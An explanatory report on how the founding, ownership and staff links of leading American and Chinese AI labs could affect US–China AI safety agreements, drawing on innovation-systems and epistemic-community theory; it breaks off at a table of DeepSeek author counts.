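# How the different origins of American and Chinese AI labs affect the prospects for international safety agreements

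## How could the way AI labs are founded affect agreements between countries?

A small number of organisations in the United States and China train the world's most capable AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Some began as start-ups backed by venture investors, and some as research groups inside large internet firms. Others came out of university departments or are institutes that a government set up and funds. The two governments have started to discuss the dangers of AI and rules that both might keep. A government that signs an agreement on AI makes a promise about organisations that it mostly did not create and does not run, so their origins may affect what it can promise.

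An AI lab is an organisation, or a unit of one, that trains general-purpose AI models. The term includes Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, but not the American government's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos. A frontier lab is one whose models are among the most capable at the time. A lab's formation path is who founded it, which institution the founders left, and who funded it. If the formation path still matters years later, it is probably because of lasting effects such as a division of voting shares, a habit of publishing, a government shareholder or a set of old colleagues abroad.

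### The national innovation system

A lab forms within what economists call a national innovation system, the network of firms, universities, state bodies, financiers and rules through which a country produces and uses new technology. The economist Christopher Freeman first used the phrase in 1982, in an unpublished paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bengt-Åke Lundvall's *Innovation System Research* traces the idea to Friedrich List, who argued in 1841 that a country trying to catch up with Britain needed an active state to build its infrastructure and its "mental capital".

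Freeman put the concept into print in 1987, in a book about how Japan had caught up with the West. He described a network of public and private institutions that together "initiate, import, modify and diffuse new technologies". *Systems of Innovation* (Soete, Verspagen and ter Weel, 2010) identifies four parts of Freeman's network: a ministry of trade and industry that chose strategic sectors, company research departments that absorbed foreign knowledge and built on it, new ways of organising skilled work, and conglomerates large enough to keep the gains from an innovation inside their own supply chains.

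Lundvall's *The Learning Economy and the Economics of Hope*, which reprints the introduction to his 1992 volume, gives a reason why the nation should matter. Most innovation comes from people learning from one another, and much of what they pass on is tacit, or hard to write down. They exchange this knowledge more smoothly when they share norms and a way of interpreting each other. Lundvall separated a narrow system of organisations that deliberately look for new knowledge, such as research departments, technological institutes and universities, from a broad one that also includes production, marketing and finance. He expected countries to differ in how firms organise themselves and deal with one another, what the public sector does, how finance works, and how much research is done and by whom. He acknowledged that education and training should also have been on this list. The broad system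 is the useful one for AI labs, since the narrow one would include the university a founder left but leave out the investors who funded the lab.

The American economist Richard Nelson added evidence from individual countries in a 1993 volume, which defined a national innovation system as "a set of institutions whose interactions determine the innovative performance of national firms" and focused mainly on the institutions that support formal research. *National Innovation Systems*, his retrospective on the project, lists the 15 countries it covered: six large rich ones, four small rich ones and five with lower incomes. The United States is among them, but China is not. Others have since applied related frameworks to China. For example, *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited*, which appeared online in 2025, uses expert interviews to map the flows of skills, knowledge and money between government,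 industry and universities in Chinese AI. It examines whether China can lead the field, not whether Chinese labs would hold back.

The approach explains well why countries that grow at a similar pace can innovate in quite different ways. It focuses on the links between organisations, and there is solid evidence that these matter. In the 1970s researchers at Sussex University compared successful innovations with similar failures and found that the successes came from firms whose departments talked to each other and to their customers. The approach also explains why policies are hard to transfer between countries. Soete and colleagues point out that a measure that works in one system may have no effect in another. An international agreement would face the same difficulty, because a duty to test models before release would involve a different set of firms, ministries and funders in each country.

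This literature also covers disputes between countries. Around 1990, Americans complained that they paid for basic science while Japan collected the profits. According to Lundvall, a 1991 OECD meeting in Montreal concluded that such conflicts would stay within reasonable limits only if the parties better understood how much their systems differed. This implies that ignorance of the other side's system is a source of conflict, but leaves open whether the difference itself is one.

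The main weakness of the innovation-systems approach is that it describes more than it predicts. The complaint dates from the time of the founding books. *National systems of innovation* (1993), an article in *Technology in Society*, opened by noting that the concept still lacked an agreed definition, a theoretical basis and precise measurement. Edquist and Laatsit (2022), in *The Activities and Functions of Innovation Systems*, repeat Edquist's 1997 verdict that the approach offers no established and stable relations between variables and so falls short of a formal theory. Even the theory they hope for would explain past innovations without forecasting new ones. Lundvall concedes that the concept states no general laws of cause and effect, but he thinks social science should not seek such laws because it always deals with particular histories, and he maintains that the concept does help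 people to foresee events. On AI agreements the critics have the stronger argument, because an analyst who knows that a country's labs grew out of its universities knows where to look but does not yet know whether those labs will keep a promise.

### From a shared norm to a treaty with inspections

Coordination between countries can be loose or strict. A shared safety norm is a loose form, an expectation about safe conduct that need not be in any law. For example, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, under which developers of the most advanced models have a special responsibility to test them for safety, though nobody checks whether they do.

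A voluntary commitment goes a step further, because a company makes a specific promise in its own name. The main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, promised to set limits on the risk they would accept and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits.

An incident hotline lets governments warn each other when something goes wrong. According to a Fudan University account, official talks on AI between the United States and China date to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both sides said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue.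 Washington called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it an "AI" dialogue, according to the announcements reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. In mid-November, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

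A treaty with inspections is among the strictest kinds of agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful example because it applies to private businesses. International inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, and both the United States and China are members.

Stricter forms of agreement require more from the labs. A norm requires researchers and managers to believe in it. A company pledge requires managers who will keep it even when a competitor does not. A hotline is looser than a pledge in that it restricts nobody's conduct, but a government can warn only about incidents it knows of. An engineer has to notice the incident, and the company has to tell its own government quickly, against its commercial interest, before officials can decide whether to tell a rival power. Inspections require still more. The lab has to keep records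 that outsiders can read and admit visitors it may suspect of spying, and the state needs the legal power to compel access if the lab refuses.

Strict agreements require less trust than norms do. Two countries that share only a norm have to take each other's word for everything, while inspectors can check some of what each country claims. So a feature of labs that helps with a norm may do little for a treaty.

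### Four ways in which structure could matter

Contact, the most personal of the four, depends on whether the researchers on each side know and believe one another. A former classmate who works at a rival lab can convey better than a written report whether the lab ran a serious safety test or a token one. Lundvall would expect such exchange to weaken across borders, but he also thought that science-based fields, which include AI research, would be the first to become transnational because their knowledge is easier to write down. The founders' previous workplace could matter too. In Lundvall's account, university scientists earn recognition by spreading their results, while firms work for profit and lean towards secrecy, so people who leave a university to start a company bring habits of openness to a place that rewards secrecy.

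Trust of this kind seems to have measurable effects, at least locally. Soete and colleagues report a study of 102 European regions in which social capital, roughly the strength of local networks and norms, accounted for about 15 percent of the change in income per head between 1990 and 2002. But those regions had similar laws and no military rivalry, and the finding concerns prosperity, so it is limited evidence about trust between American and Chinese labs.

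Owners' incentives depend on whether they gain from restraint. A lab that delays a model bears the loss itself, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower risk of an accident. How much that loss matters depends on the owner. A venture fund has to return money to its own backers within a set period. A platform company, meaning a large internet firm that runs its own lab, has other income to rely on and an established reputation to protect. A government may care more about prestige or security than about revenue. One objection is that these differences disappear in a close enough race, because any owner who waits falls behind.

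Enforcing an agreement depends on whether the state can bind the lab. It can do so through law, licences, research money, shares in the company and the right to appoint people, and how a lab was founded helps determine which of these the state has. Soete and colleagues describe a line of states that coordinated their countries' technological catch-up, from Prussia through Japan and Korea to present-day China. This role seems to put a state in a strong position to enforce an agreement, but they also insist that policymakers act within the system, with aims of their own, and cannot redesign it from above. A state that has spent years helping its labs succeed may therefore be able to restrain them but have little wish to do so.

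Visibility is whether outsiders, such as foreign governments, evaluators (bodies that test models for dangerous abilities), shareholders or journalists, can check what a lab is doing. A company with shares on a stock exchange has to publish accounts. A lab that releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download for free, lets outsiders examine the finished product but not watch the training. Foreign ownership may also help because, as Lundvall notes, a foreign-owned firm belongs to two national systems, so it probably has to answer questions in both. Checks on chips and data centres depend less on who founded the lab.

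The same feature of a lab can help an agreement in one way and hurt it in another. Founder control, for example, can strengthen a lab's incentive to comply. Imagine two labs, Alder and Birch, with equally good models. Alder's founder holds 60 percent of the votes, while Birch's votes are split among five investment funds, none of which has a majority. The two labs' governments agree that if a model gives real help to someone trying to make biological weapons, its release must be delayed three months for repairs. The delay would cost either lab a tenth of its yearly revenue. Alder's founder takes the danger seriously and accepts the loss, and no shareholder can remove her for it. Birch's funds complain and press for an early release.

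A year later, Alder's founder decides that the test is badly designed and stops running it. No board member can overrule her, and few people outside her circle know. At Birch, the same change would have had to pass five sets of lawyers and would have left minutes that a regulator could later demand. Founder control has made enforcement harder and policy changes less visible. It helped in the first year only because of this particular founder's opinions, and it would not have helped under a reckless one.

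Researchers have rarely tested these links directly, so much of the argument about them is inference. The innovation-systems literature was not meant to test them. Lundvall proposed judging a system by how well it produces, spreads and uses knowledge, and Edquist and Laatsit deliberately leave the consequences of innovations out of their study. A dialogue and an incident channel also contain few promises whose keeping a researcher could measure. The existing evidence usually covers one step, such as how scientists behave after they return from abroad, and researchers must use judgement to connect that step to an agreement between governments. A simple comparison of American and Chinese labs cannot settle the question, because the two groups also differ in their laws, politics and access to advanced chips. Comparing labs of different origins within one country removes some of these differences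 but leaves a very small sample.

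## How were the leading American and Chinese AI labs founded?

An agreement would have to cover few enough labs that this section can describe each one separately. The founders' earlier employers and teachers are mostly public knowledge. The labs' first investors are harder to establish, because private companies need not publish them and press reports of early rounds often leave some out. The details below about people and dates are therefore more reliable than those about funding.

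### The American labs

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) promised research for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. The research director was Ilya Sutskever, who had earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and then worked at Google. Nine funders, including Altman, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian firm Infosys, together committed $1 billion. The money was a pledge of donations and most of the donors were individuals, although *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) described it as technology giants banding together to invest. OpenAI later said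 the nonprofit had actually received about $130 million.

Large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control, capped investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In October 2025 it converted that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI also moved away from its founding commitment to openness. In 2015 its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, but in 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training methods.

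Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. They had left OpenAI the year before, and Built In's *Anthropic* reports that they did so because they were concerned that it lacked commitment to safety. They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation. The purpose in its 2021 certificate was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The company later changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity".

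Anthropic's early funding matched its founders' concern about AI safety. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the earliest investors. Tallinn, who led a $124 million round in 2021, was already a prominent funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is a physicist by training who worked at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese search company Baidu before joining Google and then OpenAI. He is one of the few American lab heads to have worked for a Chinese firm.

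One of the leading American labs, Google DeepMind, began as a British company. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google paid about £400 million for it in January 2014 and promised the founders an ethics board as part of the deal. The founders later spent years asking for more legal independence, which Google refused in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group it had started in 2011. Hassabis still runs the lab from London.

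Meta, then called Facebook, hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor, who set up its AI research group in December 2013 and ran it like an academic lab, with open publication. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, decided that the company had fallen behind. Meta paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) counts seven researchers of Chinese origin among the unit's first eleven publicly known hires, several of them from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

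Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The company relied at first on Musk's fortune and reputation, then raised large outside rounds in 2024. It merged with his social network X in 2025, and SpaceX now owns it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Musk controlled both sides of these deals, unlike in Google's purchase of DeepMind.

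Since 2024, most founders of new American labs have been senior people who left existing ones. Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, saying it would build nothing else until it had a safe superintelligent system. It raised $1 billion from venture funds within about three months. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both companies raised this money before they had a product to sell.

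A few rich people backed more than one of these labs early on. Thiel's fund invested in DeepMind years before Thiel pledged money to OpenAI. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-chaired OpenAI and founded xAI. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and then in Anthropic. Musk and Tallinn had both warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they funded it anyway. They did so partly in the hope that careful people would build it first, and that reasoning has now led to several competing labs.

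### The Chinese start-ups

Zhipu is the oldest of the leading Chinese start-ups and the clearest example in either country of a company founded on a university group's people and research. It uses the name Z.ai abroad and changed its English company name to match in 2026, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing *Change of the English Name of the Company*. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, traces the company to the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory that Tsinghua University in Beijing set up in 1996. Tang Jie, the professor behind Zhipu, earned his doctorate at Tsinghua and has stayed there since. In 2018 the central government cleared the way for researchers at universities and state institutes to start companies. The next year, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Tang spun Zhipu out of his laboratory, paying for it partly with income from a data-analytics platform he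 ran for clients that included Google and IBM.

Zhipu's shareholders registered 10 million yuan of capital in June 2019, or about $1.4 million, a tiny sum by American standards. Tang held about 22 percent, and a partnership under his co-founder Liu Debing held nearly half. CAS Star, a venture firm with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Huakong Technology Transfer, which commercialises Tsinghua research, together held almost 23 percent.

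Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, competed in China's national programming olympiad and studied at Tsinghua. He worked on machine learning there with Tang, who once nominated him for the university's top academic award. Yang then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. According to To Vima, he came back to help with Tang's research while deciding to start his own company. Press reports name HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia, among Moonshot's earliest investors. Yang and Tang now run rival companies, each worth tens of billions of dollars.

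Three other start-ups each drew their founding team largely from a single employer, according to Tech Buzz China. For MiniMax, that employer was SenseTime, a Hong Kong company known for facial recognition. Yan Junjie, a founder of MiniMax, spent more than six years at SenseTime and rose to vice-president and deputy head of its research institute, according to MiniMax's *Management Team*. He has a mathematics degree from Southeast University in Nanjing and a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He set up MiniMax's holding company in the Cayman Islands in June 2021, when he owned 98.5 percent of it, and raised about $31 million that December. The games company miHoYo, which makes *Genshin Impact*, was an early backer.

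KrASIA, a technology news site, quotes an early MiniMax employee who said that the company borrowed heavily from SenseTime and Baidu, another of Yan's former employers, when it built its technical teams, its methods of evaluating models and its system for organising data labelling. One anonymous employee is weak evidence, but the remark suggests how a lab's origins could matter, since a lab that copies its predecessor's way of testing models may also fail to test for the same problems.

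Jiang Daxin, who had been a global vice-president at Microsoft and chief scientist of its research laboratory in Beijing, started StepFun in Shanghai in April 2023 (Liu, 2025, *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*). Harry Shum, once one of Microsoft's most senior executives, supported the company. Its backers include the venture firms Qiming and 5Y Capital. Yin Qi, who founded the facial-recognition company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026.

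Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in March 2023 with Sogou's former chief operating officer. Kai-Fu Lee, who had earlier run Google's business in China, founded 01.AI the same month.

DeepSeek, unusually, grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, worked on computer vision, and then built High-Flyer, a fund that used AI to trade on financial markets. In 2023 he made its AI research into a separate company. *Built and Owned* (2026), WireScreen's study of the share registers of five leading Chinese start-ups, reports that Liang funded the lab from the hedge fund and took outside money only in June 2026. This gave him unusual freedom. At a meeting in May 2026, according to To Vima, some investors pressed him on whether he could make much money while giving his methods away. He answered that the market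 was big enough for everyone, which a founder who depended on their money might not have said.

### Platform labs and state institutes in China

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, like Google and Meta, built AI labs inside companies that already had money and users. Tencent opened its AI Lab in 2016 and released its Hunyuan models in 2023. Alibaba's cloud division launched the Qwen models in April 2023, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed its Seed team that year. None of these labs has a founder in the ordinary sense. Executives run them and can be replaced, though the people they hire matter. ByteDance, for example, brought home a Google researcher who helped it catch up.

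Tech Buzz China divides ten active Chinese labs into five that belong to platform companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan) and five that stand alone (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun). The platform companies can put a model into apps that hundreds of millions of people already open every day. The stand-alone labs have to find an audience from scratch, win business customers one by one, or sell through another company's cloud, so they have more to lose from a delayed release.

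China also has research institutes that governments founded and mainly fund, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, both founded in 2018, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020. They train their own models and also supply the companies. Tang, who co-founded Zhipu, led the Beijing academy's Wu Dao project, which in 2021 produced what was then one of the world's largest models. When Zhipu closed its first outside round in early 2022, a company that appears to be an arm of the academy paid for its shares with intellectual property valued at about 20 million yuan instead of cash, in effect transferring some of the academy's work to the start-up.

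### Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua

Many of these people knew each other before any of the companies existed. Microsoft opened a basic-research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia, with Kai-Fu Lee as its first head. In February 2025, the magazine *The Wire China* published a list of 52 people leading Chinese AI. WireScreen found that 16 of them had worked at Microsoft, far more than at any other employer, and that most of the 16 had spent time at the Beijing laboratory. The 16 went on to run companies, faculties, investment firms and a state institute, and they appeared in all of WireScreen's eight categories except government policymakers.

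The 52 include chipmakers, professors, investors and officials as well as people who train general-purpose models. WireScreen's roll of Microsoft alumni names only two of the ten people it classes as model builders, Jiang of StepFun and Lee of 01.AI. It names four of the ten leading figures at the platform companies: the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and senior scientists at Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. Microsoft alumni are thus more common among the listed leaders of the big companies than among those of the start-ups. The alumni also stayed at Microsoft for very different lengths of time. The count leaves out people who have died, including Tang Xiao'ou, who led a group at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, founded SenseTime, and was the first director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory before his death in 2023. Through him, MiniMax and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a major state institute,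 are also linked to Microsoft.

Careers at the laboratory are hard to classify as Chinese or Western. Tech Buzz China calls it the most common Western link among the leaders of Chinese model-building teams, but notes that it is in Beijing and has a largely Chinese staff. A researcher could work there for ten years, publishing in English and learning an American company's research habits, without living abroad.

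Tsinghua matters even more to the labs themselves. Tech Buzz China found 27 researchers with Tsinghua links across the labs it tracks, more than for the next three universities combined. Five of the 52 people on the *Wire China* list now work at Tsinghua. This is partly because of Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who left Princeton for Tsinghua and in 2005 started a small, elite computer science course known as the Yao class. Its graduates work at StepFun, Tencent and Meta's new unit. Tang's laboratory also trained researchers and was known for experiments that ran until three in the morning.

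The American labs also drew people from earlier research groups. Hinton's group at Toronto trained Sutskever, and Google bought the small company that the two of them had formed with another student in 2012. Google then played a role similar to that of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, as Google researchers went on to found or staff OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### Who has left the frontier

The number of leading Chinese AI start-ups has shrunk. In January 2025 Liu described six, each valued at more than $1 billion, that the market called the "six little tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, was not on the list, but later that month its new model briefly sent American share prices down. By May 2026, according to Tech Buzz China, Baichuan had turned to healthcare and Alibaba had absorbed 01.AI's model and infrastructure teams.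 The other four and DeepSeek are the five companies in WireScreen's study.

Much the same happened in America. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that Suleyman had co-founded after leaving Google. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, as did Amazon with Adept. In both countries, start-ups that could no longer afford to compete usually ended up at a platform company.

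The number of remaining labs depends on which companies are included. Tech Buzz China counts ten Chinese labs, leaving out Baidu and Huawei, although WireScreen lists both among the established companies with their own frontier models. Those ten and the five established American labs make about fifteen. That is a small number for an agreement to cover, but a pact between only the three or four best-known companies would leave most of them out.

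The table gives each lab's origins, including the training of its founder or first head. The last column lists early backers where the first investor is not public.

| Lab | Year | Parent institution | Founder's training | First funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | None (new nonprofit) | Sutskever: doctorate, Toronto | Musk, Altman, Thiel and other donors |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Breakaway from OpenAI | Dario Amodei: doctorate, Princeton | Tallinn and others |
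| Google DeepMind | 2010 | None; Google from 2014 | Hassabis: doctorate, University College London | Thiel's fund, Musk, Tallinn and others |
| Meta | 2013 | Facebook | LeCun: doctorate, Paris | Facebook |
| xAI | 2023 | None; now SpaceX | Musk: bachelor's, Pennsylvania | Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Breakaway from OpenAI | Sutskever: doctorate, Toronto | Venture funds |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Breakaway from OpenAI | Murati: bachelor's, Dartmouth | Andreessen Horowitz and others |
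| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Tsinghua University | Tang Jie: doctorate, Tsinghua | Founders, CAS Star, Huakong |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Group from SenseTime | Yan: doctorate, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Private investors, including miHoYo |
| Moonshot | 2023 | None; Tsinghua circle | Yang: doctorate, Carnegie Mellon | Venture funds, including HongShan |
| StepFun | 2023 | Group from Microsoft | Jiang: doctorate, Buffalo (New York) | Venture funds |
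| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer hedge fund | Liang: master's, Zhejiang | High-Flyer |
| Tencent AI Lab | 2016 | Tencent | No single founder | Tencent |
| Qwen | 2023 | Alibaba | No single founder | Alibaba |
| ByteDance Seed | 2023 | ByteDance | No single founder | ByteDance |
| Beijing Academy of AI | 2018 | Beijing government | No single founder | Government |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai government | Tang Xiao'ou: doctorate, MIT | Government |

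### Private America, state-run China?

The leading Chinese AI labs, like the American ones, mostly began in the private sector, although people often describe the rivalry as one between private American companies and state-run Chinese ones. WireScreen found that none of the five leading Chinese start-ups began as a state-owned company. Their founders were a hedge-fund owner, a returning student, a professor and two executives who had left their employers, and most of their stories resemble those of Silicon Valley start-ups. The labs inside large technology companies are also similar, with Qwen holding roughly the same position at Alibaba as DeepMind does at Google.

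The Chinese state was still involved. WireScreen writes that state capital arrived after the founding in the records it examined, but two institutions that grew out of public research held shares in Zhipu from the first day. Tsinghua is a public university. The government paid for much of the research behind the start-ups, and central and local authorities were among their early customers. Canadian public money supported Hinton's work when few companies wanted it, and American labs also drew on public science, but no university received shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

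State money has since become much more important in China. Zhipu took most of its state investment from 2024 onwards, at least five years after its founding. In December 2024 two local-government funds in Beijing supplied 800 million yuan in a round of about 1.9 billion. The state-owned Zhuhai Huafa Group put in another 500 million yuan, according to Caixin Global (2025). Shanghai state investors joined StepFun's round in January 2026, and a national AI fund took a very small stake in DeepSeek that June. By the first half of 2026 nearly half of all equity investment in China was going into AI, most of it from government-backed funds, according to figures from an association of state-owned investors cited in To Vima. The usual contrast between private American labs and state-backed Chinese ones therefore describes the financing of Chinese labs in 2026 better than their founding, although founders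 still control most of the five.

### The differences that remain

Still, only China has state institutes that train large general-purpose models and pass people and technology to companies. No government founded any of the leading American labs. But Tech Buzz China's list of ten active frontier labs includes no state institute, so this difference concerns the institutions around China's leading labs more than the labs themselves.

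The labs also differ in why they were founded. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all presented their labs as a response to the dangers of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a public purpose into their legal structure. Nothing similar appears in the accounts of the five Chinese start-ups. Tang and Liang gave humanlike intelligence as their goal, and Tang saw himself as competing with Altman. This does not show that Chinese founders care less about safety, since a company's origin story may leave out some of its founder's concerns, and Meta and Google Brain did not begin as safety projects either. But employees and critics can hold some American labs to a public promise. OpenAI's history suggests that labs weaken such promises under the pressure of training costs.

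Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all came out of OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI's other leaders. The heads of these labs know each other well, and several of them parted on bad terms. The Chinese start-ups instead split from a university, a facial-recognition company, a software company's laboratory and a hedge fund, so their founders did not have to fall out with one another to get started. To Vima describes knowledge moving easily between these start-ups, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have each adopted techniques that the other developed or proved. This exchange may make it easier for them to agree on a common safety test, though there is no evidence yet that it does.

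The last difference is that founders of Chinese labs tend to have more personal ties to the United States than founders of American labs have to China. Yang and Jiang took American doctorates, and Jiang spent much of his career at Microsoft. Few founders of American labs have a comparable connection with China, and Amodei's time at Baidu was in California. Some Chinese founders also lack such ties. Tech Buzz China describes Liang as the rare founder of a top Chinese lab who is not known to have spent time at an American or other Western lab, and KrASIA's account of Yan's career includes no such period. Old colleagues who could carry messages between the two countries will be easier to find at StepFun or Alibaba than at DeepSeek, whose core researchers all studied in China.

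## Do scientists who return from abroad carry safety norms home?

Many of the people who build China's AI models are returnees, scientists who studied or worked abroad. They bring home skills and contacts, and the hopeful view is that some also bring convictions about which experiments are reckless and what a company should test before it releases a model. If enough of them did, American and Chinese labs would share some safety norms before diplomats proposed any rules, and each side would have people who could judge whether the other was sincere in its promises.

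A well-known theory and a famous precedent support the idea that scientists who return from abroad bring safety norms home. Most of the evidence about the scientists themselves covers where they have worked, which is easier to record than what they believe.

### How expert ideas crossed the Cold War

The theory comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for deciding whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. They can come from different disciplines, and working in the same field is not enough to make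 people an epistemic community. For example, two chemists who disagree about whether a gas harms the atmosphere do not belong to the same one.

Haas described such a group's influence on governments as a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. First, officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate and whose outcome depends on what other countries do. They may not know what their own country's interest is, so they ask experts. The experts interpret the problem by explaining how it works and what different actions would probably lead to. Some then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view becomes routine. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments begin to define their interests in similar ways and find it easier to agree. Haas thought such cooperation could outlast the balance of power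 that first produced it.

The start of the sequence fits AI well. Officials in Washington and Beijing cannot tell how dangerous the next generation of models will be, and the risk to each country depends partly on the other's labs.

The precedent is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argued that a group of American experts created the ideas behind the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. In the 1950s and early 1960s, physicists, economists and strategists at universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, developed a theory of stability. Each side would refrain from attacking first if it knew that the other could strike back, so weapons that could survive an attack made both sides safer. The theory also implied that missile defences could be dangerous, because they might tempt their owner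 to strike first and would push the other side to build more missiles.

These experts had to persuade their own government before they could persuade others, and most senior officers found the new theories odd. Several of the experts advised President Eisenhower. Jerome Wiesner, who had directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence, wrote that the study had convinced him no feasible programme could protect the American people in a global nuclear war. Adler adds that the experts formed several factions, united mainly by opposition to rival schools, so a community can be influential without agreeing on everything.

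The ideas then reached Moscow through published work, official talks and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. Adler cites an account of early talks in which the Western delegates expected to win over the Soviet side by logic alone. But in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told the Americans that defences saved lives and that offensive missiles were the problem. The American government made the experts' ideas the basis of its negotiating position, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two defensive sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved, which is consistent with Haas's claim about persistence.

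The usual objection is that the Soviet Union had ordinary strategic reasons to sign. By 1969 the United States had decided to build a missile defence of its own, and the Soviet Union, which was poorer, had good reason to avoid that race. Adler presents his account as a rival to explanations based on power, but both could be partly right. Fear of the race may have led Moscow to negotiate, and the experts' theory may have shaped the treaty it signed.

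The Soviet case is hard to apply to AI because hardly any of the Soviet experts were returnees. The Soviet state let few scientists live in America, so the ideas reached them through meetings, papers and negotiators. The case is good evidence that contact between experts can matter, but it does not show whether a scientist has to have lived abroad. It also suggests that a norm spreads best when one government has already adopted it and brings it to negotiations, which returnees cannot arrange.

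Later research has done little to settle how widely the mechanism applies. Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) found that the concept had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked at groups of scientists in single cases. Researchers also tend to choose cases in which experts seem to have mattered. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis at American University, examined the scientists and strategists who supported American–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. It noted that many of the programmes eventually faltered, which others usually blame on high politics and changing national interests.

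One study in Haas's volume, on the economists who planned the postwar economic order, suggested that expert agreement took effect only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Haas concluded that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow experts. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase down the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, few people outside the industry had strong feelings about refrigerants. AI is now at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China, so by Haas's reasoning experts should have less influence over it.

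### Who the returnees are

The most detailed evidence about the staff of a Chinese frontier lab concerns DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly work that shows researchers' affiliations year by year, based on their publications. In June 2026 they published an update for Stanford University's Hoover Institution that added two more papers.

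| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
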